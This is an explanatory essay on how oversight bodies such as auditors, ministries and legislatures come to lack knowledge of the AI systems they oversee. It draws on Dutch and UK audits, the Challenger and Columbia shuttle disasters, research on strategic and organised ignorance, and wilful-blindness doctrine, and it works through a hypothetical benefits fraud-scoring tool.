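# How oversight institutions come not to know about the AI systems they govern

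## What must an oversight body know about an AI system?

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking how other organisations build and use AI systems. Many kinds of institution have this duty. Regulators enforce rules on companies and sometimes on public bodies. Auditors examine how governments spend money and whether programmes work. Legislatures question ministers, and inspectorates visit police forces, prisons and schools. A central ministry answers for agencies that run their own daily affairs, and senior managers inside an agency answer for the teams below them. All of these are oversight bodies, and the agency, police force or company they check is the overseen body.

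Few people in an oversight body ever watch an AI system at work. They learn about it from the overseen body's reports, inspections, complaints and occasional leaks. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz sorted such channels into two kinds, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide for members of the US Congress, still uses their terms. In "police patrol" oversight, the legislature itself looks for violations in a sample of what agencies do, for example through annual budget hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, the legislature sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions and raise the alarm, and it steps in when they do. For example, Congress investigated and changed the law after journalists and an inspector general reported in 2014 that veterans had died while waiting for care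 from the US veterans' health service.

An audit covers only what it samples. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch government, looked closely at nine algorithms for *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). Two years later it asked 70 government organisations what AI they had, and they named 433 systems. Britain's National Audit Office chose six case examples for *DWP's approach to innovation* (2026), its study of a benefits department that serves about 23 million people.

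Fire-alarm oversight is weak in a different way, because it relies on people to complain about problems they may not know about. AI makes this worse. A veteran on a waiting list knows that she is waiting, but a claimant usually doesn't know when a computer has moved her file to the top of an investigator's pile. She can complain about a late payment, but not about the software.

### Four levels of knowledge

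An oversight body needs to know four things about an AI system:

1. that the system exists, and where the overseen body uses it;
2. what it decides or influences;
3. how well it works, and for whom;
4. what it has done to people.

A hypothetical benefits agency buys a fraud-scoring tool from a supplier. The tool scores each claim, and a high score means the claim resembles past frauds. A ministry oversees the agency, and the national auditor can also examine it.

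The first gap in knowledge arises when the agency buys the tool. It comes as an optional module in a contract for case-management software, and the agency's purchasing records describe it as an upgrade. When the ministry asks its agencies for an inventory of their AI uses, the officer who fills in the form looks for AI projects, finds none and returns it blank. He has answered in good faith, but the ministry now believes that the agency has no AI. Something similar seems to happen on a large scale in real governments. The Netherlands Court of Audit reports in *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) that only 5% of the 433 Dutch systems, or about 22, appeared in the public Algorithm Register. Ewout Irrgang of the Court said that people can control risks only when they know about them, as quoted in NL Times (2024).

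Suppose the ministry does find out about the module. The agency truthfully assures it that the score is only advisory and that a caseworker makes every decision. But caseworkers take claims in order of score, they have time for only the top 5%, and payments stop while a review is open. The score determines whose claims they review and who goes without money during the review. Asking whether a different score would have changed what happened to the claimant is a better test of influence than asking whether the tool "decides", which would miss this effect.

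A British exchange in the autumn of 2026 raised much the same point. The MP Ben Spencer asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) how many claims AI models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as sex, race or disability. In its reply of 22 October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department said it does not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. It gave no referral or outcome figures, but listed other measures against fraud and error, including Targeted Case Reviews, which check Universal Credit claims at risk of being incorrect. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to identify claims for review, with staff making all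 the decisions. The two statements are compatible, since the test may have started after the reply, and selecting a claim for review is not the same as referring it for fraud investigation. But an MP who had only the reply could not have told whether AI had any part in choosing which claims to check.

The third level is performance. Suppose the invented agency scores 100,000 claims in a year and reviews the 5,000 with the highest scores. Caseworkers find fraud in 1,000 of them, a hit rate of one in five. That is the only performance figure the agency's ordinary records can provide, because nobody reviews the other 95,000 claims. To learn what the tool misses, the agency would have to review a random sample of them. If it checked 1,000 and found ten frauds, it could estimate that the tool had missed about 950, give or take several hundred. By that estimate, the tool would be catching roughly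 half of all fraud.

The supplier advertises 95% accuracy, which is correct on these numbers because the tool rightly flagged 1,000 frauds and rightly passed over 94,050 honest claims. But the figure is useless as a guide, since a tool that flagged no claims would be right about 98,050 claims and score 98%.

Averages also hide which groups are wrongly investigated most often. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 reviews were of lone parents and found 40 frauds, while the other 4,000 found 960. The hit rate is 4% for lone parents and 24% for everyone else. The agency investigates 24 honest lone parents for each dishonest one, compared with about three to one among other claimants. If it doesn't record household type with each review's result, nobody can discover this difference.

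The Netherlands Court of Audit found in 2024 that the Dutch government does not know whether many of its AI systems work as intended. Without performance figures, an overseer can leave a bad tool running or force out a useful one. In an earlier audit, the Court pointed to the Social Insurance Bank, which had stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets. Dropping a tool like that also has risks, because civil servants then do more by hand and get fewer warnings of possible misuse.

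Finally, an oversight body must know how the system affects people. In the example, 4,000 honest households had their payments stopped. An error rate does not measure how much this harmed each of them. A missed month may put a family behind on the rent if it has no savings, but barely affect a family that does. The agency's database marks each case "reviewed, no change" and has no field to show that a score triggered the review. Complaints go into a folder for late payments. Each household knows what happened to it, and some caseworkers suspect a problem, but the ministry cannot even roughly count the people harmed.

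A British tax case shows the scale such harm can reach, though there is no sign that it involved AI. HMRC, the UK tax authority, stopped child benefit for 23,000 families because its data falsely showed that they had emigrated. It had dropped a check against payroll tax records. The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC had failed to "adequately consider" the effect on those families, according to the Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026).

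Overseers do not necessarily reach these levels in order. The Dutch government introduced its Algorithm Register after the childcare benefit scandal, in which officials wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud and algorithms had a central role in identifying the supposed fraudsters (DutchNews, 2024). In that case, the harm came before the attempt to find out which systems existed.

### Secrecy, opacity and inaction

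People often describe all of these gaps as a lack of transparency, which runs together several problems with different cures.

One of them is secrecy, where someone knows and hides it. The agency's fraud manager might have the 4% and 24% figures in a spreadsheet and keep them from the auditor, perhaps because she thinks publishing them would help cheats. The auditor then needs the power to demand documents, and any dispute will be over what the agency may refuse. The same question arose when the US House of Representatives investigated a military defeat of 1791, in what is generally considered the first formal congressional investigation. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Washington concluded that the executive should hand over such papers as the public good permitted and withhold any that would injure the public, and he then cooperated. But the power to demand documents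 doesn't help if the information was never produced, for example if nobody at the agency ever calculated the hit rate for lone parents.

Technical opacity means that nobody, including the developers, can explain how a model reaches its results. White and Lidskog (2021), in *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, observe that discussions of AI transparency confuse this with commercial secrecy, the expertise needed to read code, and the complexity of software in use, among other things. They also argue that nobody can fully know AI, and that regulators should therefore treat ignorance as a normal condition of their work rather than a deficit to overcome. This is persuasive for the inner workings of a neural network, or for effects that spread slowly through a whole society, but much less so for the fraud tool. Every figure in that example came from counting claims, and nobody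 had to examine the model's inner workings to get it. The agency could replace the model with a one-page checklist that any clerk could explain, and the ministry would be just as ignorant if the form still came back blank.

In a case of inaction, the overseer knows about the problem and does nothing, so more information would not help. For example, the auditor sends the lone-parent figures to the minister, who reads them, but the tool keeps running.

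Ignorance and inaction are harder to separate than that example suggests. In August 2025, ten months after the Court of Audit published its 5% figure, the Dutch cabinet acknowledged that registration was still insufficient and that high-risk uses therefore lacked adequate oversight, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op Rapportage AI en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025). The cabinet could not say what every unregistered system did, but it knew that such systems existed, and from then on the gap depended partly on what ministers chose to do. Some officials avoid finding out because knowing would oblige them to act. Scholars call ignorance that serves someone's interests strategic ignorance. Under the legal doctrine of wilful blindness, a court can treat a person as having known a fact if they suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it.

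### Ignorance as something organisations produce

Researchers in ignorance studies treat ignorance as something people and institutions create and maintain, often without meaning to, rather than as the starting point before anyone investigates. They assume that they can study how this happens.

Much of the early work on ignorance was about science. *Why Science Does Not Know* (Wehling, 2021) begins its history with Ludwik Fleck, a bacteriologist who argued in 1935 that learning to see a scientific fact also means losing the ability to see what contradicts it. His point was neglected for decades. Then in 1985 the sociologist Michael Smithson argued that ignorance is socially constructed in the same way as knowledge, and that a complete sociology of knowledge needs a sociology of ignorance. Around the same time, the philosopher Jerome Ravetz was writing about cases like the ozone hole. Chemists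 had assessed some risks of chlorofluorocarbons before mass production began in the 1930s, but they never considered that the gases might rise to the stratosphere and break up there. In 1987 Robert Merton added the idea of "specified ignorance", a gap in knowledge that people recognise and know they need to fill. The Dutch cabinet's position in 2025 is a fair example of specified ignorance.

The best-known branch of the field is agnotology, a term the historian Robert Proctor brought into print in the 1990s. It has mostly dealt with deliberate deception, above all the tobacco industry's long campaign to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. Wehling considers this focus too narrow because it leaves out ignorance that nobody intends. The sociologist Linsey McGoey's *Strategic unknowns* (2012) widened it in another direction by studying how ignorance can serve as a resource for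 deflecting or obscuring knowledge. Both deliberate and unintended ignorance matter for AI oversight, and the invented agency shows how extensive the unintended kind can become.

Every institution is ignorant of nearly everything, so a researcher who takes this approach will always find some ignorance. Saying that an institution produces ignorance is of little use unless the researcher identifies the arrangement responsible and explains what would be different without it. For AI, three arrangements are the main candidates. Each could create a structured blind spot, a lasting gap in knowledge that comes from how people have organized work, law or contracts.

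The first possible cause is devolved responsibility. The ministry left the agency to use the tool, judge whether it counted as AI and report it, so one officer's reading of a form determined what the ministry believed. If this is an important cause, an outsider who visits and counts the systems in use should find some that self-reporting missed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a related idea, structural secrecy, in which division of labour and hierarchy can keep information from those who need it without anyone intending to.

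The contractor boundary is the legal and practical line between a public body and its supplier. Information crosses it only if a contract or a law requires it to. The supplier may hold test results that the agency never bought the right to see. Overseers would then probably know less about purchased tools than about tools that agencies build themselves.

The third is records law, which governs which documents public bodies must create, keep and disclose. No rule required the agency to record that a score had triggered a review, so no later request could retrieve that fact. Where the law does require such a record, overseers should be able to count the people affected.

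Another explanation is that organisations lack the people to do the checking. *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (Civil Service World, 2026) reports that the National Audit Office thought HMRC was right to look for innovative solutions, but traced errors in the child benefit programme partly to staffing problems. If a shortage of experienced staff is also the main problem in AI oversight, new reporting and record-keeping duties will mostly create more paperwork for overworked officials.

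## How can an organisation miss what nobody is hiding?

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, already knew that these seals sometimes eroded in flight. They had measured the damage, written reports on it and presented it at formal reviews, and NASA had kept flying the shuttle.

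Many people concluded that managers had gambled with lives. Congress had underfunded the shuttle, NASA needed fees from satellite companies, and more flights meant more income. On this view, managers ignored their engineers and broke the rules on passing safety concerns upward. Scholars call this the "amoral calculator" model of misconduct, in which managers weigh the gain from a violation against the penalty they risk and go ahead if the gain is greater. If the model is right, heavier penalties should prevent such violations.

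Diane Vaughan began with much the same view. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the case looked like "a typical case of misconduct". She changed her mind after consulting an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) argues that the managers had followed NASA's rules, even where official investigators thought they had broken them. She also doubts that the model fits most other cases. When the criminologist Peter Grabosky examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, he found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

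### The normalisation of deviance

The booster's designers had not predicted any damage to the O-rings. When some appeared, the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters treated it as a heightened risk. They traced it to something peculiar to that flight, fixed the problem, and concluded from tests and calculations that the seal could tolerate that much erosion. Several flights then came back undamaged. When damage next appeared, they judged it against what they had already accepted, so the amount they considered acceptable grew. They made these decisions one at a time, and each looked reasonable to them. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

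Comparing the shuttle flights side by side would have revealed a pattern of O-ring damage. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, counted one damaged O-ring in this type of booster joint during the first nine flights. More than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, had such damage. Wiley Bunn was in charge of quality at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. He told the commission that his staff had the data but had never assembled it, and that once assembled it "just jumps off the page at you". After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers charted temperature against damage for every launch and found the link with cold that the engineers had been unable to show the night before the launch.

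When an organisation normalises its problems, its records contain incident reports that were each closed with a separate explanation, and limits that it relaxed after someone breached them. No single document shows the incidents together. A benefits agency would leave similar records if it logged every wrongly stopped payment as a separate clerical error.

### Structural secrecy

Outsiders could have spotted the trend, and NASA had several layers of people whose job was to look for such trends. Vaughan argues that they missed it because of structural secrecy, which is unintended and arose at NASA in several ways.

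Division of labour was a major reason NASA missed the problem. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and no senior official could study them all. Before each launch, the group responsible for each component presented its assessment at a Flight Readiness Review, where people from outside the group tried hard to find faults in it. But these reviewers relied on the group for the underlying engineering, so they could challenge only what it presented and were unlikely to notice if it had started from a wrong assumption.

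NASA had also narrowed what its lower offices had to report. Until 1983, project offices such as the one at Marshall had to tell the managers of the whole shuttle programme about flight safety problems and trends. NASA then dropped this requirement. The official who proposed the change later described it as an attempt to streamline the system. The presidential commission found that Marshall sent those managers none of its monthly problem reports for 1984 and 1985. The safety directorate at the Johnson Space Center, where the managers worked, was not on the distribution list either. A safety contractor there received a statistical summary without descriptions of the problems. An investigator can usually piece together the facts of such a case from existing files. The reporting rules and distribution lists then explain why the overseer never had them.

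Information also gets lost in summaries. In the summer of 1985 Jesse Moore, the NASA official in charge of space flight, heard at a review that a higher pressure in a leak test would reduce erosion of the seals. Nobody told him that this pressure probably blew holes in the putty protecting the seals, or that erosion had become frequent at about the time engineers adopted it. The commission concluded that Moore was misled, though nobody had set out to deceive him.

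In *Beyond evidence versus truthiness* (Paul and Haddad, 2019), a lobbyist for an environmental group in Brussels describes how long studies of a product's environmental effects shrink as they move up to decision makers, until they become a "one-pager" with colourful charts and no section on limitations. This is one person's account, but anyone with access to the files can compare successive versions of a finding to see whether the caveats disappear while the conclusion stays much the same.

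Specialist language makes problems easier to miss. NASA labelled a part "Criticality 1" if its failure could destroy the shuttle, and "Criticality 1R" if a backup would also have to fail first. The joint that failed on Challenger had been Criticality 1 since 1982. But staff at Marshall and Thiokol kept writing 1R on most of their problem reports, and a contractor's database still had the wrong label more than five weeks after the accident. A manager who read those reports could easily believe that a second seal would hold if the first failed. The phrase "acceptable risk" was no more informative, because every component needed that designation before a launch. Vaughan found a transcript in which a member of the commission investigating the accident and a NASA manager misunderstood each other because the member did not know what the manager's terms meant. An overseer can check for such problems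 by comparing the label on everyday paperwork with the one in the master record, and by asking people in different offices what the label means.

NASA had safety staff, but many depended on the units they checked. Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At headquarters, one of the chief engineer's 20 staff spent a quarter of his time on shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. After many hours of testimony, the presidential commission noticed that no witness had mentioned the safety staff. This kind of dependence is visible in budgets, organisation charts, and the minutes of important meetings where the checkers are absent or say nothing.

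Several of these mechanisms operated together on the night before the launch. Thirty-four people at three sites joined a telephone conference with no video. Thiokol's engineers, worried about the cold, recommended a delay. NASA managers attacked their analysis. Thiokol's representatives then left the line to confer in private, and their managers reversed the recommendation before they returned. The people at the other two sites did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at those sites had been expecting a postponement.

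### The case against the managers

In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a review of Vaughan's book on the disaster, the philosopher Robert Allinson (1998) accuses her of excusing people who had received a clear warning. The engineers who knew the seals best had opposed the launch, and four Thiokol managers overrode them. NASA's middle managers then kept the dispute from their superiors, who later testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known about it. Allinson thinks it hardly matters that no rule required the middle managers to report the dispute, because "Urgent conditions cry out for rules to be violated." He also objects that these managers asked the engineers to prove the flight unsafe, which nobody could do, when the people who wanted to launch should have had to prove it safe. Finally, he quotes Vaughan's statement that top officials purposefully weakened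 the safety system, which he finds hard to reconcile with calling the disaster a mistake.

Vaughan had responded to the general charge in her article from the same year. She writes that people must answer for the harm they cause and that punishment is appropriate but "does not go far enough". If an agency dismisses a manager, the next one will face the same schedule and read the same summaries. She adds that all but one of the contractor's engineers left the conference expecting more damage to the seals but no catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe had kept quiet because he followed NASA's norms about who could speak.

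Allinson is persuasive about that last night. The managers on the line had heard the engineers' objections themselves, so division of labour does not explain why they failed to pass them on. His argument explains much less about the preceding years, when the booster group itself recommended every flight. The senior managers' testimony even supports Vaughan, since it suggests they would have acted on information that never reached them. Allinson is also right that somebody chose to cut the safety staff. Structural secrecy can arise without any intention to conceal, but people decide who reports to whom and who pays the checkers, and an investigator can hold them to account for those decisions.

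### Columbia as a test

If Vaughan was right, punishing individuals or rewriting procedures would not stop the same failures from returning. The last paragraph of her 1996 book predicted another accident. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on its way home, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a large piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers who saw film of the strike asked for satellite images of the damage, and managers turned them down.

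The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a history much like that of the O-rings. The shuttle's design did not allow for foam strikes, but foam may have come off on every mission, and NASA came to treat the damage as routine maintenance. After Challenger, NASA had begun sorting problems into "in-family" (within past experience) and "out-of-family", so that unusual ones would get more attention. It came to class foam as "in-family", so foam got less attention. In October 2002 a large piece hit a booster. Managers gave this strike a lower status than earlier ones of its kind, then postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight.

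Summaries also failed again. The engineers who analysed the strike stressed that the debris was 400 times larger than the standard piece in their computer model's database. A manager relayed their work to the mission's leaders orally and briefly. He mentioned uncertainty about the size of the debris and where it had hit, but led with the finding that the heat would not burn through. The engineers also had to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the satellite images, which they could hardly do without seeing the damage.

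NASA's safety offices had changed less than the agency believed. NASA created a new headquarters safety office after the Challenger accident, but the safety offices at its field centres still got most of their money from the activities they checked. The General Accounting Office, which audited the US government for Congress, pointed this out in 1990, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. NASA had still not centralised the funding by Columbia's final flight in 2003.

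This is weaker confirmation of Vaughan's theory than it first appears, because she helped to write the findings. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, describes how the board's chairman read her book two weeks after the accident and the board later took her on. According to the NASA history *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. The auditors' warning about funding is better evidence, since it came six years before her book. The board investigators' comparison with other technical faults from the same period is also better evidence. NASA grounded the shuttles, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked parts that could obviously lead to the loss of a vehicle. Managers under the same pressures stopped flights when they recognised a danger, which is hard to explain if they simply put the schedule first.

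NASA was slow to accept the comparison. After Vaughan testified to the board, a senior official telephoned her and spent two hours denying that the accidents had anything in common. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would decide, among other things, what counted as an anomaly. When the next shuttle flew in July 2005, it also shed a large piece of foam, as BTW Media recounts, but this time NASA paused and made design changes before flying again.

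### Organised ignorance

At NASA the crucial facts about the O-rings were in the files. In other cases nobody collects the facts, because the forms have no place for them. Paul and Haddad give the example of Austria's vaccination records. Austria's regions either did not collect data on individuals or did not share it, so researchers could not properly evaluate the national programme, even though politicians and journalists often quoted vaccination rates. Officials said a central register would cost too much, though Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands have such registers.

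Paul and Haddad think policy researchers should study a gap like this as seriously as they study knowledge. They borrow the idea from the sociologist David Bloor, who argued that historians should explain true and false scientific theories in the same way, instead of looking for social causes only when scientists were wrong. For policy researchers, this means asking who maintains a gap, who uses it and which data systems keep it in place, as they would ask how officials arrived at a statistic. This approach discourages them from assuming that every gap is either something not yet studied or something deliberately hidden.

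In Austria they found no deliberate plan to keep the data imprecise, but they did not think the gap was an accident either. They call it "convenient uncertainty", because better data would also expose how well regions and doctors were performing. That is plausible, but they do not show that this convenience kept the gap open. Expense and a federal system of government might have been enough to explain it.

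Other researchers put less weight on anyone's interests. In *Organised ignorance*, Knudsen, Pors and Bakken (2023) use the title term for ignorance that emerges from everyday practices, structures and power relations, without any single actor planning it. They introduce a collection of studies. In one, Ursula Plesner and Lise Justesen follow a prestigious public digital project that failed to deliver its promised savings. Almost everyone involved helped to deny the failure, for different reasons and without needing to agree on a story. A related idea, institutional ignorance, treats not knowing as an ordinary part of how institutions work.

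One study in the collection concerns AI. The managers of a public project did not know how their own algorithm worked, though it was supposed to support the decisions of caseworkers who dealt with unemployed people. Instead, they made hopeful assumptions about its users, imagining highly motivated jobseekers who read and wrote Danish easily, and ignored obvious objections.

Organised ignorance is harder to trace than a missing report. Staff in different roles tend to explain the same gap differently, and the gap remains even when any one explanation no longer applies. Often the organisation also reports a total with confidence, but nobody can break it down. An overseer can test for this by asking for the total by region or household type and checking whether staff would have to collect new data to answer.

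## When does it pay an institution not to know?

Nobody seems to have planned the gaps in Austria's vaccination records, but Linsey McGoey studies cases where people do use ignorance for their own ends. In *The logic of strategic ignorance* (2012), she argues, against the common view, that ignorance can be an asset and not only an obstacle to power. It can help an institution obtain resources, deny liability after a crisis, and claim expertise when outcomes are hard to predict. An agency might ask for a bigger research budget because nobody understands a new technology, then cite the same uncertainty to deny responsibility for an accident. In the drug-licensing dispute that McGoey examines, doctors, regulators and manufacturers each tried to show that they had known less than the others.

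*How to study strategic ignorance in organizations* quotes McGoey's definition, which covers both "obfuscation" and "deliberate insulation from unsettling information". People who obfuscate usually know the facts and stop others from seeing them, while people who insulate themselves can truthfully tell an inquiry that they did not know.

### What it costs to find out

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a benefits agency's fraud-scoring tool has a serious flaw. An audit costs £100,000 and is certain to find the flaw if it exists. Repairing the flaw costs £3 million. If the agency leaves a flaw in place, there is a 30% chance that it becomes public, perhaps through a journalist or a court case. The agency then pays a penalty of £4 million if it did not know about the flaw and £20 million if it did.

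If the agency does not audit, its expected cost is 0.2 × 0.3 × 40, or 2.4. An audit costs 1 and finds a flaw one time in five. The agency then pays 30 to repair the flaw, because leaving a known flaw alone would cost 0.3 × 200, or 60, on average. The expected cost of auditing is therefore 1 + 0.2 × 30, or 7, so an agency that counts only its own costs will not audit.

The public would want the agency to audit. If a flaw does 100 worth of harm to claimants whether or not anyone discovers it, then not auditing leaves them with an average of 20 in harm that the agency could prevent for 7.

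Some obvious remedies do nothing to change the agency's choice:

| Change to the example | Cost of not auditing | Cost of auditing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 7 |
| The audit is free | 2.4 | 6 |
| The penalty for a known flaw doubles to 400 | 2.4 | 7 |
| The penalty for an unknown flaw rises to 120 | 7.2 | 7 |
| Repair costs 5 | 2.4 | 2 |
| A warning raises the chance of a flaw to 80% | 9.6 | 25 |
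| The same warning, and the penalty is 200 either way | 48 | 25 |

Auditing pays only if the penalty for ignorance exceeds about 117 or repair costs less than 7. Making audits free is not enough, because most of the expense comes from having to act on the result. Harsher punishment for known flaws doesn't help either, since an agency that knows about a flaw already repairs it. Even after a credible warning from a caseworker, the agency is better off not looking, unless the warning also makes its claim of ignorance harder to believe.

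This is the "amoral calculator" model again, and Grabosky's cases suggest that public bodies seldom calculate so carefully. The arithmetic can show when an institution benefits from not knowing, but not whether people respond to that incentive. Psychologists and economists have tested whether individuals do.

### Avoiding information in the laboratory

In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published an experiment on what they called "moral wiggle room". *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) describes it and reviews later work. A participant chooses between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5. Her choice also pays a stranger either $1 or $5, but at first she cannot see which option pays the stranger more. It may be B, in which case generosity costs her a dollar, or it may equally be A, which is then better for both of them. She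 can find out for free by clicking a button.

In the original experiment, 44% of participants chose without finding out how their choice would affect the other person. Someone who takes the $6 without looking can tell herself that she may have harmed nobody. If she had looked and found that taking it would hurt the other person, she would have had to give up $1 or accept that she had cost a stranger $4.

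*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined studies of this type covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. Forty percent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when experimenters provided it. This fits the idea that people look for excuses that let them keep a good opinion of themselves.

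The share who stayed ignorant varied widely around the average, from 16% to 73% across the 14 published studies that Grossman and Hua compared. In one experiment, the share fell sharply when participants had to state whether they wanted the information, and was lowest when the information appeared unless they declined it. Some studies found no effect. Grossman and Hua think inattention may explain a sizeable part of the apparent avoidance.

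The 40% rate comes from individuals in a laboratory and can't be used as an estimate of how many agencies avoid audits. The participant decides whether to look, takes the money, and needs an excuse that satisfies only herself. In an agency, an analyst would do the looking, another department would pay for the repair, and a minister might take the blame. The agency's excuse may also have to satisfy a court. The participant chooses only once, whereas agency staff may have colleagues who keep warning them. Shared responsibility could make avoidance easier in an agency, but colleagues with professional duties could make it harder, and the experiments don't settle which effect is stronger.

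The result about defaults seems the most useful for oversight. Nobody at the agency will learn how often its tool wrongly flags lone parents unless someone asks for the figure to be calculated. If the software produced that figure every month, a manager would have to take a visible step to avoid seeing it.

### Who does the ignoring?

Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, see wilful ignorance throughout ordinary working life, among people who don't try to find out things they could, and perhaps should, know in their jobs. Some fear for their careers or want to stay comfortable. Others believe it is someone else's job to ask, or trust that senior people know better. Alvesson and colleagues think researchers too readily assume that top managers direct wilful ignorance. Applying McGoey's theory can lead to that assumption, since an obvious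 way to apply it is to look for the senior people who benefit from ignorance.

They also distinguish not wanting to know from being unable to find out easily. In one of their examples, a school principal may have doubted that some teachers did what the school claimed, but never visited the classrooms. The next principal visited them. By contrast, a junior trader selling complicated housing securities before the 2008 crash might have had no particular wish to avoid the truth but little ability to find it. A senior partner at the same bank could have found it much more easily, and may have preferred not to.

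Alvesson and colleagues' longest example concerns Tristan Harris, a design ethicist at Google who sent a presentation about addictive products to 15 or 20 colleagues. By the next day about 400 people had it open at once, and staff from every department wrote to agree with him, but nothing happened. Alvesson and colleagues suggest that employees stopped asking because the subject seemed unwelcome, so no one needed to forbid it. They admit that this is somewhat speculative. They also call the chief executive's silence "key", which gives senior leaders a larger role than the general theory suggests. The two theories also cover somewhat different cases, because Alvesson and colleagues exclude fraud and the calculated use of ignorance to gain power.

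*Juggling Ambiguity in Sustained Ignoring Work* (Essén and Alvesson, 2026) has much better evidence. It draws on nearly 5,800 pages of documents, 23 interviews and 44 recordings of witness hearings to study Karolinska, a Swedish medical university with an adjoining hospital. Karolinska recruited the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini in 2010. He replaced patients' windpipes with plastic tubes, and the patients suffered severe complications. Over five years, warnings about him reached managers at five levels. Karolinska dismissed him in 2016, after critical reports in *Vanity Fair* and on Swedish television.

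Before Macchiarini arrived, four of his five referees had praised his technique but questioned his moral compass and his appetite for risk. The recruiters decided that a genius was bound to attract critics, and asked for another reference from the mayor of Tuscany, a known admirer. When two of the hospital's own staff later described the complications to senior professors, they were told that the matter was too advanced for the professors to understand. Managers treated Macchiarini's talent as beyond doubt and his patients' condition as almost impossible to know, a combination that Essén and Alvesson call "ambiguity-juggling".

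From 2014 the warnings became formal and detailed, and managers responded by finding out more. Karolinska commissioned an external review, which ran to about 1,500 pages and found Macchiarini guilty of research malpractice. Shortly afterwards the head of the university announced that it had cleared him. Each warning the managers dismissed made it worse for them to discover that it was right. One employee explained that the more time passed, the worse it would be to realise they had neglected a genuine risk.

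Essén and Alvesson found no coordinated plan, and some managers described real confusion. But they conclude that people were unwilling to look largely because they wanted to protect a possible breakthrough and the reputations of Karolinska and its managers. These findings support Alvesson's view that nobody has to direct the process, and McGoey's view that it serves somebody's interests. They offer less support for blaming ordinary staff, because several of them raised the alarm. Many of the interviews took place years later, and witnesses at the hearings had reason to appear innocent.

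### How the law answers

In the audit example, the agency gains from ignorance because the penalty is much lower for those who did not know. The doctrine of wilful blindness removes that advantage in some cases. The US Supreme Court set out the doctrine's test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The court held that people are wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

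If a court were certain to treat the agency as having known, not auditing would cost 12 and auditing would be cheaper. The agency would have to put the chance of such a finding at about 48% before auditing became the cheaper choice. It would often escape that finding, because a 20% chance of a flaw is hardly a "high probability" and failing to order an audit may not count as a deliberate step. A warning that raised the chance of a flaw to 80% would satisfy the first part of the test, which gives managers a reason to discourage warnings.

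Constructive knowledge requires less proof. A court treats someone as knowing a fact if they ought to have found it out, whether or not they suspected it. But the court must then decide how much checking was reasonable.

When an organisation is involved, a court also has to decide whose knowledge counts. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) outlines two main approaches. Under the identification doctrine, a company knows what its "directing mind and will" knows, usually its most senior people. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court can add together what different employees know. Suppose an analyst knows that the fraud tool flags mostly honest lone parents, a caseworker knows that payments stop when it flags someone, and neither has told the director. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the agency knows that its tool is cutting off honest families, but under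 the identification doctrine it doesn't.

Under the identification doctrine, an organisation benefits from keeping bad news from its senior leaders. The legal scholar Elise Bant argues in *Rethinking Public Responsibility* (2024) that rules focused on individuals may encourage companies and governments to adopt structures that scatter knowledge. The collective knowledge doctrine can err the other way, by attributing to an organisation a conclusion that nobody in it reached, such as the pattern of O-ring damage that NASA's quality staff never pieced together.

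Perrier proposes to measure what a company knows by how quickly and reliably it could have found out. Each available method of checking gets a score:

score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + t/τ)

Here t is the expected time for the check and τ is a reference time that suits the context. The company's score for a fact is its best method's score, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score passes a threshold, which depends on the stakes and the legal standard. For example, suppose τ is eight hours and the threshold is 0.7. A database query that takes one hour and is wrong 5% of the time scores 0.84, so the company counts as knowing the answer even if nobody ran the query. If the only method is a 160-hour search through paper files with a 2% error rate, the score is 0.05 and the company doesn't count as knowing. Perrier suggests that a decision not to run a quick and reliable query could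 support a finding of wilful blindness.

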